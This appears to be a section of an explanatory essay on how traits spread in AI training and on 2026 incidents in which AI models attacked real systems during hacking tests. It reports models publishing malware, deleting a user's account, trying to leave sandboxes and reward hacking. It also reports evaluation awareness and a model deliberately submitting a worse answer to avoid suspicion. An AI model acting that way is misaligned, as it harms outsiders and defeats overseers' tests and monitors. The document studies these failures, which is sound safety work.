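A trait can spread during training even if the grader doesn't check for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulated model with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Some of the model's possible actions carried a label that had no effect on the reward. Labelled actions became more common when they happened to be better than the others, and rarer when they happened to be worse. Similarly, a school that admits pupils on exam marks will get more pupils with private tutors, even though it doesn't consider tutoring when it admits them.

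*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a rule from population genetics to describe how fast this happens. If a share *p* of a model's answers has some trait, the log-odds of the trait, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise or fall according to how much better or worse those answers score than the alternatives.

Suppose a bad habit appears in 1 per cent of answers and the grader favours it, so that each training step adds 0.01 to its log-odds. After 100 steps it appears in 2.7 per cent of answers, which a developer might overlook. It appears in half of them after 460 steps and in 99 per cent after 920. If the grader instead penalises the habit, so that each step subtracts 0.01, it falls to 0.4 per cent after 100 steps and keeps shrinking. The same training rule can therefore spread an unwanted goal, as in the smarter-species comparison, or remove a fault, as in the safe-aircraft comparison, depending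 on what the grader rewards.

Beam's developers predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began and a constant fitted on a single run. Such predictions are encouraging for engineers because they are closer to a stress calculation for an aircraft wing than anything available in 2023. But engineers can make them only if they know which misbehaviour to measure and have examples of it.

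Variety in training may make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, reached a similar conclusion using a simplified model, in which reward-seeking prevailed given enough variety, however unlikely it was at the start.

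Suppose a model practises 1,000 tasks, split evenly by kind. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 rounds of practice if there are ten kinds, but only two if there are 500. Working out what the grader wants helps with every task, so it gets 1,000 rounds either way. Developers usually correct a narrow habit, like the game program's running to the right, by making training more varied, but more variety could encourage the goal of working out what the grader wants.

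Good traits can spread too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model in realistic scenarios for qualities such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction also improved its behaviour in other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspected that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. The result supports LeCun's expectation that people can shape what machines want, but a model that had only learned what graders like would also do well on many such tests.

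### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI systems had attacked real targets during tests of the systems' hacking skills. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The testers switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks.

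Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three such incidents on 30 July. It later found a fourth. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In September Anthropic published an assessment of why the models had behaved as they did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen outside computers installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, and the model used one company's login details to enter its database.
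- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
- A research model that Anthropic has not released broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up. The command for giving up did not work, so it went on to break into an outsider's computer.

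The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, involving Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately given the models internet access. Across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a passage of its technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). The models' attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI said the agents showed "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" of a severity it had not anticipated, Cyber Daily reports.

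METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the July break-in at Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Højmark and colleagues had measured a similar interest in graders in o3, though the two may have had different causes.

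### Dominance, subgoals and recklessness

None of these accounts describes a system that wanted power over people for its own sake, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. These cases support LeCun's claim that intelligence need not bring a drive to dominate.

The incidents fit Hinton's and Russell's account of instrumental subgoals better. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its software, a phone number to get the address, and money to get the phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to look for money. The money was a means of finishing its task, as keeping the off switch out of reach was for Russell's coffee robot.

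However, these models did not try to keep themselves running, the other standard example of a subgoal. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it accepted every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down. These models gave up readily when they saw no way to succeed, but a model that had to keep running to reach its goal might behave differently.

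Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's investigators later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly stated this about only 1 per cent of the evidence. People who have committed to a plan do something similar, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

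The investigators also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by that route. A reminder to keep to the systems named in the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately beforehand, but 40 per cent of the time when given three turns earlier.

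Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually acknowledged that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It continued despite evidence that the company was real, but stopped completely when the operator gave clear notice that access was forbidden.

The UK case gives less reason to think that a warning helps. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent wrote that the website it was using was probably "genuinely real", yet it still treated the software developers there as part of the test. AISI examined the case in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. When it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Mitchell had argued that a machine clever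 enough to be dangerous would understand what people wanted, but Mythos 5 attacked even though it apparently did understand, at least when asked.

LeCun's explanation, that the sandboxes were badly built, accounts for much of this. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test computers had been isolated as intended. A setup mistake left AISI's tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also said it had not been clear beforehand that models with alignment training needed to be told not to manipulate people. These are ordinary faults that accident investigators find and engineers can fix.

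Yet the species comparison does not depend on malice, as the example of the Lake Pețea snails shows. A system that treats outsiders merely as means to complete its task could do great harm if it were powerful enough, and better sandboxes do not change how it treats them. The lack of a dominance drive therefore does little to support LeCun's position.

### Whether newer versions behave better

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight of its models on them. One test was a hacking task that a model could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Another set of tasks did not involve hacking but required the model to get past the boundary of its sandbox. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

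| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking task | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Apart from the setback with Mythos 5, the sandbox results match what the engineering comparison predicts. The hacking results do not, because Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. Anthropic cautions that an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test and may not rank the models precisely.

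The improvement continued in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Months later, the more capable Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

A rate of 3.1 per cent is still very high by the standards of aviation. An agent that met 100 such situations and chose independently in each would have a probability of 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent, of crossing the boundary at least once. Agents meet far fewer such temptations in ordinary work than in a test designed around them, but companies run enormous numbers of agents.

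Differences between companies suggest that developers have a good deal of influence over how often their systems cheat. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers cheating by AI agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Astra and Fable were among the most capable public models but were near the low end of the list, which suggests that cheating does not simply grow with capability.

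In September, however, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Safety therefore does not improve steadily or automatically from one version to the next, which was also true of aircraft.

Investigators traced the Comet crashes to one cause, whereas Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat for a higher score, is the main reason its models differ in their attempts to leave the sandbox. One experiment supports a link between reward hacking and such attacks. None of the eight models in the table attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. If so, developers can reduce the problem by repairing the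 training tasks that reward cheating, but they would first have to find those tasks, which Anthropic says becomes harder as models advance.

### Models that suspect a test

All these figures come from tests, and the models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, which makes the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent harder to interpret.

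In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the tasks it classifies as likely tests and 20 per cent of the rest. If it classifies 96 per cent of test tasks this way, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 20, or about 2.7 per cent. If it classifies only 10 per cent of its real tasks this way, it will misbehave in about 18 per cent of them. The test result would not distinguish this model from one that misbehaves 2.7 per cent of the time everywhere.

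Suspecting that a setting is fake can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking task, the model treated at least part of the setting as fake in every run with severe harm. The setting was fake, so some of the models were right, and their behaviour may exaggerate what they would do to real people. The real incidents make this less reassuring, because Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet.

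Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. In later tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 began sabotage unprompted, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

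Unlike a turbine blade, a car can be built to detect when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can come to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Researchers exposed the difference in emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, and AI developers can likewise monitor their systems in real use.

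Such monitoring works only if the system cannot mislead the monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block dangerous actions, would reliably have caught behaviour like that in the incidents. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. But Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier case from Anthropic's own records, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

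Researchers also monitor models' internal activity. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Opus 4.8, this monitoring found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even though neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues avoid relying on what a model says about itself by changing its beliefs through invented documents. They are unsure how long this will work, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.
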